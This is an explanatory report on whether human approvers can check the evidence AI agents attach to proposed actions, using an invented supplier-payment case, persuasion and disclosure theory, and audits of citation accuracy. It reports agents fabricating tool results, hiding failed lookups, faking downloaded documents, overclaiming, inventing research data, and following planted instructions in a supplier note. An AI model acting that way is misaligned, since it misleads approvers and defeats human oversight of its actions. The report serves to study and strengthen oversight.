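# Can people who approve AI agents' actions verify the evidence the agents supply?

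## What the approver sees and what checking it would take

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser, a command line, email or a payment service. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model plans steps toward it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. The scaffolding then runs the call, but a developer can make it wait for a person's approval first.

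An approver leaves the agent to work alone until it reaches an action that needs consent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, draws on a scale of autonomy with five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call the approver's arrangement runtime approval, because the user allows or refuses individual operations while the agent is working. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show confirmation prompts and display a tool's inputs to the user before the call goes out, but it does not mandate any particular design for the interaction.

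### One payment, from task to execution

In an invented case, the finance manager of a furniture maker tells an agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week. One is for $18,400 from a timber supplier. The agent opens the invoice, finds the supply contract in the company's files, and finds an email with new bank details for the supplier. It runs an account check, a lookup that reports whether a bank account belongs to a named firm, and gets a match. Then it writes a call to the payment tool with the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number.

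The company has set the payment tool to require approval. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build agents with its software, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application shows the call to a person, who approves or rejects it. The same run then continues from the saved state, making the payment if the person approved it. If the review takes a while, the developer can store the state and resume the run later.

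The finance manager sees a prompt to approve a payment of $18,400 to the supplier's account ending in 0937. The prompt lists three reasons: the contract makes payment due on delivery, the supplier confirmed its new bank details by email on March 3, and the account check succeeded.

An application can copy the payee, amount and account number in this prompt directly from the pending call, but the agent writes the reasons and chooses the evidence for them. The approval mechanism doesn't require any reasons. OpenAI's sample code for an agent that cancels customers' orders prints only the name of the tool, so a person reading that output would learn that the agent wants to cancel an order but not which one. Developers who attach a justification are trying to give the approver more information, but whether it helps depends on what the approver can do with it.

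### What the approver has to settle

Before approving the action, the finance manager needs to know whether it is the one described, whether the evidence is true, and whether the evidence justifies the action. A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

The manager checks whether the action is the one described by comparing the description with the call. If the agent wrote the whole prompt, the account number on the screen might not be the one in the call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, therefore want the prompt to show the tool, file and recipient as recorded by separate software, not as paraphrased by the agent. Even an exact copy of the call can mislead, because a prompt shows only the next step. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals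 only. A supplier's note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the action is forbidden because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

The evidence is true if the contract, the email and the account check exist and support what the agent wrote about them.

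The contract, the email and the account check can all be sound and the payment still be wrong. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same request and tools, but a background fact, such as the limit on a payment authorization, makes the payment permissible in one and prohibited in the other. The tools can omit that fact without returning anything false. An approver who reads only what the agent passes along is in the same position as the agents tested. If company rules require a second signature above $15,000, the finance manager could study all three pieces of evidence without finding out.

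### Four faults in the evidence, and how to find each

*Fabricated evidence* has no source behind it. The agent cites an email that nobody sent, or reports an account check that it never ran. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers a case similar to the false account check. It counts an agent as overclaiming when the agent reports reading files in full but never accessed at least one of them and does not disclose this.

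The manager can catch an invented email by looking for it in the mailbox, which is a single step with a yes-or-no answer. The account check is harder to verify because the agent can write "account check succeeded" whether or not it ran one. The manager has no record to inspect unless the lookup service, or other software outside the agent's control, kept a log.

An *unsupported claim* cites a real source that does not support it. Suppose the contract is real, but payment is due thirty days after the furniture maker accepts the goods, not on delivery. Or suppose the email is real and contains the account number, but came from an address the supplier has never used. The email then shows that somebody sent new bank details, but not that the supplier did.

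To check whether a source supports a claim, the manager has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. The time this takes depends on the document's length, and doing it well takes some competence, since a definition on page two of a contract can change the meaning of a clause on page nine. The source may also support only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which audits the citations in AI answers to biomedical questions, first checks whether a cited source exists and then whether it supports the claim. The second check needs a category between yes and no.

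A link does little to shorten this work, because a working link shows only that a source exists. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks on a web citation, in an "increasing hierarchy of verification difficulty": whether the address returns a page, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the facts, numbers and dates in the claim match the page. Software can do the first check with a single request and without understanding the text. A claim fails the last check if the page contradicts it or doesn't contain the information. If the prompt links to the timber contract and the link works, the manager knows that the company has a contract with this supplier, which was probably never in doubt.

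An approver can conclude even less from a broken link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, they infer that the model made the address up, but the page may have existed without being archived. The finance manager can't use this method because no public archive holds the company's contracts and email.

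*Selective evidence* is true but leaves out contrary evidence that the agent knew of or could have obtained. In the payment case, the same mailbox might hold a later message in which the supplier warns customers that its bank details have not changed and that someone is impersonating it. Or the delivery note might record that a third of the timber arrived split. In either case, the approver could check all three of the agent's reasons and find them true. The agent may not have intended to deceive, because a three-line justification has to leave out nearly everything.

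The manager now has no link to follow or passage to read. Someone has to think of what might be missing and then search for it in the mailbox, the delivery records and the list of past payments. The search can end when a contrary document is found, but until then the next folder might contain one. In a benchmark like that of Zhang and colleagues, the designers know which facts bear on the decision (the authorization limit) and which do not (the display label of a cost center), but the finance manager has no such list. The manager also relies on evidence chosen by the agent, which needs approval to proceed.

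A trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent did and what its tools returned, narrows the search somewhat. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) models it as a sequence of steps, each with a piece of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. From a complete trace, the manager could see that the agent had opened the supplier's warning and left it out of the prompt, but the trace would not include a warning that the agent never looked for.

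*Stale evidence* was once accurate but no longer is when the action runs. Evidence can go stale in two ways, which need different remedies.

The source may already have been out of date, or stale, when the agent read it. For example, the agent may have correctly quoted a contract in the company's files that expired in December, while a renewal with different payment terms is in somebody's inbox. To detect this, the manager has to look for a later version or ask the supplier which terms apply now. Rao and colleagues use "stale" more narrowly, for a web address whose page has disappeared, but here it also covers an expired contract that still opens.

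Evidence can also go out of date between the time the agent gathers it and the time the payment runs. Suppose the agent confirms at 10 a.m. that an invoice is unpaid, and the manager approves the payment at 4 p.m. If a colleague has paid the invoice by hand in between, the company pays twice. Computer security has long called this fault "time-of-check to time-of-use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, apply the term to agents. The agent reads a state in one step and acts on it in the next, but an attacker or unrelated process changes the state before it acts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the outcome as action on a stale copy. Lilienthal and Hong study the gap between two of the agent's own tool calls. Waiting for human approval can stretch that gap to hours, or to days if the developer stores the run and resumes it later.

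A change made after approval is harder to detect when the payment call identifies the supplier by its record number in the accounting system instead of by a bank account number. Anyone who edits the bank details in that record after the approval redirects the money, and the action is then no longer the one described. Comparing the call before and after approval wouldn't reveal the edit, because the record number stays the same.

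To catch a change of this sort, the approver would have to check the current state, but a check made before the approval can go out of date before the payment. The last check therefore has to come after the approval, immediately before the payment, so in practice software has to do it. Course slides from UT Austin on authorization for agents put the steps in the order intent, approval, recheck, receipt. The receipt records the effect, verified by checking what actually happened rather than by relying on the agent's account.

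With each successive problem in this series, the approver has to do more of the checking without help from the prompt, although the check doesn't always take longer. Looking up whether an invoice is still unpaid may take ten seconds, far less than reading a contract. For a fabricated email, the agent has named the place to look. For an unsupported claim, it has named the document, but the approver has to read it. When the evidence is selective, the approver has to look in places the agent did not name. A change after the check can happen when the approver has already finished.

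### Provenance, and two reasons people skip the checks

Approvers would have less of this work to do if each item in the prompt carried its provenance, a record of where the evidence came from, when the agent obtained it and what happened to it afterwards. The account number in the payment call might come from the contract or the email, or the agent might have invented it, and the approver can't tell which from the digits. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent moves to cancel job abc123. A reviewer who sees only the request and the tool call cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. Provenance also shows how old evidence is, so a manager who sees at 4 p.m. that the account check ran at 10:02 a.m. knows the result is almost six hours old. The record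 is most useful when it comes from a trusted recorder, meaning software outside the agent's control that logs the agent's actual tool calls and their results.

Approvers who can check an agent's evidence may still not do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of searching for information oneself. For example, a finance manager who would normally phone a supplier about new bank details might skip the call because the prompt shows a successful account check. This can happen on the first prompt an approver sees.

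Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more prompts. Anthropic describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Wang and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to reorganize one part of a program and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent writes and each command it runs. The furniture maker might receive forty invoices in a week. If each comes with three pieces of evidence, the manager has 120 items to open and read, not counting any search for what the agent left out.

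## Theory: what evidence shows when its supplier chose it

A finance manager with 120 items of evidence to open in a week will leave some unopened, so it matters how much reassurance an unopened item gives. That depends more on how often the agent would attach an equally favorable item to a payment that should not be made than on how favorable the item looks.

### Bayes' rule and the favorable prompt

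Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds. If 2% of payments are unsafe, there is one unsafe payment for every 49 safe ones, and the odds are 1 to 49. The evidence changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if unsafe ÷ chance of this evidence if safe)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the evidence leaves the starting belief unchanged, however encouraging it sounds. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) defines one observation as more favorable than another if it leads to a higher estimate of quality from any starting belief. He proves that comparing likelihood ratios is enough to determine which observation is more favorable.

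Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are unsafe. It finds favorable evidence, such as a real contract or an email that does contain the account number, for all 980 safe payments and 18 of the unsafe ones. The manager sees favorable evidence for 998 payments, 18 of which are unsafe, so the evidence lowers the risk on any one of them only from 2% to 1.8%. The two payments without favorable evidence are both unsafe, so its absence is a strong warning, but the manager sees that warning only twice in 1,000 payments.

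Now suppose a colleague phones each supplier on the number in the company's own records, and this check passes 99% of safe payments and 20% of unsafe ones. About 970 safe payments and 4 unsafe ones pass, so a payment that passed has a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. Of the roughly 26 that fail, 16 are unsafe. The call works much better because unsafe payments usually fail it. It would lose most of its value if the colleague took the phone number from the email with the new bank details, since a fraudster would answer and confirm everything.

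The calculation gives the same result whatever the agent's reason for picking favorable evidence, whether it is trying to win approval or following instructions to give reasons in favor.

### One pass out of five

The effect of selection is easy to calculate for test results. Suppose a coding agent has written a faulty change that has a 50% chance of passing any one test, independently of the other tests. The chance that it fails all five of five tests is 1 in 32, so it passes at least one about 97% of the time. An agent that reports only a single pass can therefore nearly always do so truthfully.

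The table starts from a 2% chance of a fault and supposes, generously, that a sound change passes every test.

| What happened | How often a faulty change manages it | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It passed one test that the approver chose in advance | 50% | 1.0% |
| It passed at least one of five, and the agent reported a pass | 97% | 1.9% |
| It passed all five | 3% | 0.06% |

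An approver might read "the test passed" in either of the top two cases. To tell them apart, the approver has to know how many tests the agent ran and who picked the one in the report. Real tests of one program tend to fail together, which would lower the 97%, but an agent can also run far more than five tests.

Milgrom analyzed a seller with the same freedom. When a buyer can take in only a few of the seller's observations, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own) where the seller always reports the most favorable ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues turned a version of this into a laboratory game with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026). A sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow, draws N balls from it and shows a receiver at most K of them. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red.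 The sender earns more when that estimate is higher, whatever the urn's color.

Suppose a sender draws balls from an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, compared with 10% in a yellow urn. If the sender drew only one ball and it is an A, the receiver should conclude that the urn is red with 82% probability. If the sender drew 50 balls and showed an A if there was one, the probability is barely above 50%, because the sender would almost always find an A in a yellow urn too.

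Farina and colleagues prove that as the number of balls drawn (N) grows while the number shown (K) stays fixed, the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess falls to zero, though it may rise first. When the sender shows three balls, their predicted correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.84 as the draw grows from three balls to ten, because a sender who has ten balls and still shows poor ones almost certainly has a yellow urn. With a draw of 50 balls, it falls to 0.22.

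Requiring the sender to show exactly K balls doesn't help when N is large, because a sender with plenty of good balls already shows all K. Requiring three pieces of evidence in every approval prompt would have the same weakness, because the agent would still choose which three.

### When silence counts as bad news

Selection would do less harm if approvers could safely assume the worst about anything the agent left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows when that assumption is correct, using the example of a seller who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and know that the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie but may say as little as they like.

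A seller with a full box of 100 apples will announce it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better to announce that too, and so on down until only a seller with an empty box gains nothing by speaking. Economists call this unraveling. By the same logic, buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavorable, so he does best to disclose everything that matters.

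The result depends on conditions that approval prompts mostly don't meet. If they did, the finance manager wouldn't need to search for missing documents. An agent seeking approval would attach every clean delivery note it had, so the manager could infer that a missing note was a bad one.

Grossman's seller can't lie because anyone can verify the count for free after the sale. A quotation from the timber contract comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but an account check that no trusted recorder logged is far from it. Even free verification may only lead the sender to omit facts instead of lying about them. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), AI models played a game in which a sender describes, for instance, a used car to a receiver with a limited budget for checks. When one pair of models played again with the receiver given the true value of everything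 the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable attributes instead.

The buyers also have to know what the seller could have shown. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which Milgrom calls an extreme assumption. The finance manager doesn't know which folders the agent opened. Suppose that safe payments always have clean delivery notes and unsafe ones never do, and that the agent looks for a note on half of all payments and attaches it only if it is clean. Of 1,000 payments, 510 arrive without a note: the 20 unsafe ones and 490 safe ones for which the agent never looked. A missing note therefore raises the probability that a payment is unsafe only from 2% to 3.9%. If the agent had looked every time, a missing note would always mean an unsafe payment. A complete trace would help because the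 manager could see whether the agent had looked.

The supplier must also have room to show everything. A three-line justification leaves out good news as well as bad, so the manager can't infer much from any one omission.

Buyers must also follow the reasoning through. Farina and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jin and others in which receivers were not skeptical enough when senders showed them nothing, and senders took advantage by hiding unfavorable evidence. An approver rushing through forty prompts is unlikely to be more skeptical than those receivers were.

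Finally, the seller discloses because it loses money by staying silent. An agent that writes its justifications the same way however approvers react won't disclose more when one manager becomes suspicious. The manager will refuse more payments, many of them safe, until somebody changes the agent's instructions or training.

Grossman also considers products whose quality is too hard to verify. Their sellers can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers have reason to suspect low quality if a seller offers less than full cover. An agent has no money to refund, but the company that sells it could promise to cover misdirected payments. The analogy is imperfect because Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown. Approvers can prevent some misdirected payments by checking, and they have less reason to check if they are fully covered.

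### Choosing what to investigate

An agent that had to report everything it found could still choose what to look for. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a prosecutor in this position. The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome, and the judge knows the design.

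Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everybody. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. A prosecutor who wants more convictions can choose a less precise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which adds another 30. An incriminating result then means a 30 in 60 chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor has neither lied nor withheld anything.

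The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She would decide 70 cases in 100 correctly by acquitting everybody. With the investigation she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct decisions. She would do better with a higher standard. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could incriminate only about 3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones.

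Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers already have the information and decide how much of it to show, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides what to find out and then has to show all of it. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) say this obligation can arise if the receiver watches the test or if an institution requires the sender to report every test and its outcome. A trusted recorder could be that institution for an agent. It would stop the agent from hiding results, but the agent could still run an account check that most frauds pass and never suggest phoning the supplier. The record would be complete and accurate, but the evidence would be weak. To prevent this, the company itself has to prescribe the check.

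In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor can design any investigation. An agent with a fixed set of tools can't, so the example is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The example also depends on a judge who acquits by default. If a manager would approve a routine payment with no evidence, an agent seeking approval has no reason to investigate, since the result could change the decision only from approval to rejection.

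A manager who has time to verify only one claim should therefore be wary of letting the agent pick it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyze a listener who must accept or reject a request and can check at most one of two facts. Suppose a payment is safe only if the bank details are genuine and the goods arrived. If the agent picks the claim to verify, it can pick the true one, and the manager will approve every payment with a single fault. Picking the claim by coin toss would catch half of those payments on average.

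Glazer and Rubinstein prove a limit on how well any such rule can work. Across three payments (one safe, one with only the bank details wrong and one with only the goods missing), the chances of a wrong decision always add up to at least 100%. The coin toss reaches that limit, with no errors on the safe payment and a 50% chance of error on each of the others. Random checks aren't always best, though. Suppose the listener wants two scores to add up to at least 1, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Asking for proof that at least one score is above two thirds then leads to a mistake in 1 case in 6, compared with 1 in 4 for a random check.

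### When a check is worth its cost

An approver should check when

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

If there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $5,000, and a check has an 80% chance of finding it, the check is worth $80. If the chance of a fault is only 0.1%, the check is worth $4. Checking by a five-minute phone call costs $5 if the manager's time costs $60 an hour, so the manager should make the call in the 2% case and skip it in the 0.1% case.

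The value of a further check depends on the chance of a fault after the manager has read the prompt. The agent's favorable evidence lowered that chance from 2% to 1.8%, so the check is still worth $72. A manager who gave that evidence as much weight as an independent phone call would put the chance at 0.4% and the check's value at about $16, and would wrongly skip a check that cost $30.

Reviewers can also easily overestimate their chance of finding the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Checks like these do almost nothing to reveal such a defect, however long they take.

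Asking also has a downside. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. A later version, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), applies one penalty whenever the agent asks and another if the person then oversees. An approver who accepts a request without checking it has been interrupted without gaining any protection.

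### After a long run of good payments

Suppose the manager starts out believing that 2% of payments are faulty, about as firmly as if they had seen one fault in 50 payments. After 950 more payments without a fault, a sensible estimate is one in 1,000, or 0.1%. A phone call still costs $5 but now saves only $4 on average, so it is reasonable to skip it on each payment. Over the next 10,000 payments, about 10 faulty ones will go through and cost $50,000. Calling every supplier would have prevented $40,000 of that loss but cost $50,000 in time.

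So a manager who stops checking isn't necessarily careless, but the estimate of 0.1% can be wrong without the manager noticing. If nobody checks a payment, a silent fault on it goes undiscovered and the payment is recorded as good. The fault rate may also jump when the developer replaces the model behind the agent. The $5,000 is also an average, and for the rare payment on which a fault would cost $500,000, the same check is worth $400 even at a fault rate of 0.1%.

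Someone who profits from bad payments can also exploit the manager's habits. Economists study this with inspection games, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies to AI. Cheating is profitable if the inspector never checks, but if the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and the checks are wasted. In equilibrium, cheating happens just often enough for a check to be worth its cost. For the $5 phone call, that rate is 0.125% of payments. A larger penalty for cheating lets the inspector check less often but doesn't lower the rate of cheating. The paper also cites work by Rahman showing that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest, which is the reasoning behind planted errors.

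### What has to come from measurement

The rates in the payment examples are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If favorable evidence accompanied 10% of unsafe payments instead of 90%, the same prompt would lower the risk from 2% to 0.2%, which is below the risk remaining after the phone call. Only measurement can show which figure is closer for a given agent. It has to cover how often unsafe actions come with favorable evidence, including true evidence, so the share of the agent's citations that are wrong is not enough on its own.

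Theory also can't show how people actually respond to selected evidence. When the sender in Farina and colleagues' game had drawn one ball and showed an A, receivers on average put the chance of red at 82%, as Bayes' rule requires. When the sender had drawn 50, they put it at 64%, though an A from a fully selective sender would justify barely more than 50%. Part of that gap was reasonable, because a minority of senders refused to show misleading balls, but receivers still discounted the evidence less than the senders' actual behavior warranted. The receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and they learned the true color after every round. An approver usually doesn't know how much evidence the agent had to choose from and doesn't learn for a long time whether the last approval was a mistake.

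## Audits: how often agents' citations and reports are wrong

A finance manager would most like to know how often a payment that should be rejected comes with evidence in its favor. Audits mostly measure something easier to check, the share of citations, sentences or finished reports that contain errors. They test answers to research questions and completed tasks rather than approval prompts, so their figures apply to approval only if an agent justifies an action about as carefully as it writes a report. One audit counts web addresses, another sentences and another whole papers, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. Many of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

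### Invented web addresses

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given in answer to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They used software to request each page and counted an address as dead if the server returned an error or never answered. They did not count it as dead if the server refused access, since sites often do that to block automated visitors. They classified a dead address as vanished if the Wayback Machine held a copy of the page, and otherwise as invented.

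On that test, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% of 641 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% of 11,309 for Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 per question and invented 3.5% of them, or one or two per report. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, fewer than half the 53,090 in the paper's abstract.

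The test counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, so Rao and colleagues' description of these rates as lower bounds is doubtful. On the other hand, the test can't detect an invented claim that an agent attaches to a real address.

The share of cited web addresses that are dead also varies by subject. When three newer models answered expert questions in 32 fields, 8.2% of the 168,021 addresses they cited were dead, either because the model had invented them or because the page no longer existed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

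### Invented results after a tool fails

An approver can notice a dead link, but a made-up line such as "account check succeeded" gives no visible sign that it is false. An agent has most reason to invent such a line when the lookup is down. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do in that position by giving agents built on 11 models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete. GPT-5 then compared each final answer with the task and the document, and judged whether the agent had disclosed the problem.

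| Problem that the agent met | What counted as hiding it | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool could open the file | Answering without mentioning the failure or naming another source | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file opened but lacked the information | Answering as if the file contained it | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one lay beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
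| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The document to download did not exist | Not reporting that it was missing | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the download. On average, they did this in 22% of tasks with no download tool and 45% of tasks where the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if anything in its answer or the file hinted that the contents were made up, so these rates include only undisclosed fakes.

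Agents' logs often show the failure plainly. One agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None", and then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Someone reading the log would catch this in seconds, but without it they would have to know the right dose already.

Unlike most audits, this one comes close to measuring how often a favorable report appears when nothing favorable happened, which is the rate that matters for the likelihood ratio. An approver also needs to know how often tools fail, which the audit doesn't measure. Suppose the account lookup works 95% of the time, always finds a match when it works, and the agent hides 60% of the outages by reporting a match anyway. About 3% of the reported matches are then invented. If the lookup works only half the time, about 38% of them are invented.

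Agents hid more failures when they had to answer in a required format. Many of the tasks told the agent to pick from a list of options or reply in a fixed structure. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An approval prompt with a mandatory field for the result of the account check is also a fixed format, so adding the field to get more evidence may lead agents to invent more of it. Instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still hid 25%, 50% and 30% of failures.

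### Invented research data

Papers written by AI research systems are harder to check, because each can contain hundreds of numbers that a reader has no quick way to verify. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from hypothesis to written paper. Both fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be Skilled Researchers*, which draws on a report in *Science*. The systems also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The misbehavior "required a lot of sleuthing to track down", according to an excerpt from the *Science* report on the website Library Learning Space. *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese version of the *Science* report, dates the preprint to December 20, 2025,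 and Shah's conference talk to May 6, 2026. These accounts establish that two well-known systems misreported results, but not how often they did so.

In "Into the Unknown", a later benchmark from Carnegie Mellon, nine agents worked on open research questions from US national laboratories and submitted 135 papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of them, or 84%, had integrity defects, and that only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. None of the 135 met all the criteria set by the laboratories' scientists. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that several agents described experiments that never took place. The 84% covers integrity defects of every kind, so the share of papers with invented experiments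 is at most that. The agents included GPT-6 Astra, which did best, so the problem is not confined to older models.

Agents can also behave much better than this. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly amended something they had claimed before the study came out, making 32 corrections in total. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files, and anybody could rerun the code. The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors remained, and the trial had no comparison group without the ledger. Still, this is the only case here in which every number could be traced to its source.

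### Claims that the cited source does not support

An auditor checking whether sources support an agent's claims first has to decide what counts as one claim and which source goes with it. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues used a program that splits a report into sentences and finds the links in each. The program also applies a link at the end of a passage to any earlier sentences in that passage that have no link. It then fetches the linked page, and a language model judges whether the page supports the sentence. If the model is uncertain, the sentence fails the check.

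For example, a page that confirms the date but not the payment term would not support the whole sentence "The contract, signed in March, makes payment due on delivery." The method is also strict because it can apply a link at the end of a paragraph to the paragraph's first sentence, which the writer may never have meant it to cover. The splitting rule therefore causes some of the failures. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's judgments by hand to calibrate it.

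One audit tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4's links failed to open only once in 2,159 checks, and 94% were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, 77%. If an approval prompt listed three citations, and each independently had GPT-5.4's chance of supporting its claim, all three would do so about 11% of the time. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate, all three would do so about 45% of the time.

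More searching made the citations worse when Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls. GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% at the lowest limit to 17% at the highest, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and stayed on topic. In this test, an approver would have been wrong to trust an agent more because it had consulted a hundred pages.

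### Pages that drop out of the score

Audits can overstate how often citations support claims because auditors can't check pages that won't load. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited public search engines and research agents on 303 questions, with results as of August 27, 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. Among the research agents and GPT-5's search mode, the share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research agent. These figures exclude the roughly 15% of source pages that returned an error.

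If 15% of the deep research agent's citations also failed to load, then of every 100 citations, 85 would load and about 67 would support their claims. A user who opened all 100 would therefore confirm 67%, not 79%. Some of the missing pages are behind paywalls and may well support the claim, so the true share could be as high as 82%. A bigger problem is that the 79% excludes invented addresses, because they never load. A system that makes up an address therefore gets a better score than one that cites a real page wrongly.

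The percentages are also less exact than they look, because they rely on GPT-5's judgments of support. On 100 hand-checked examples, those judgments correlated with human annotators' at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

A citation can also pass all these checks and still be weak evidence, because the cited page may be machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classed about 16% of the distinct sources the four systems cited as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes. But if one model invents a figure and another cites the page where it appears, an audit that checks only whether the page supports the claim would count the citation as correct.

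### Where in the process the errors arise

A support rate doesn't distinguish a true claim with the wrong link from a false claim with a plausible link. A wrong link wastes some of the finance manager's time, but a false claim could cost the company $18,400. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) separates the two by working backward through the system that wrote the report.

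Deep research systems usually have several components. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each sentence that its citations fail to support, Hirsch and colleagues check the last component's input. If nothing in that input supports the sentence, the component fabricated it. If the input supports the sentence but the component dropped the citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on a note that never had one, the error is in the citation. If the component passed the claim on accurately, they repeat the test on the component before it, until they find the error or reach the original page.

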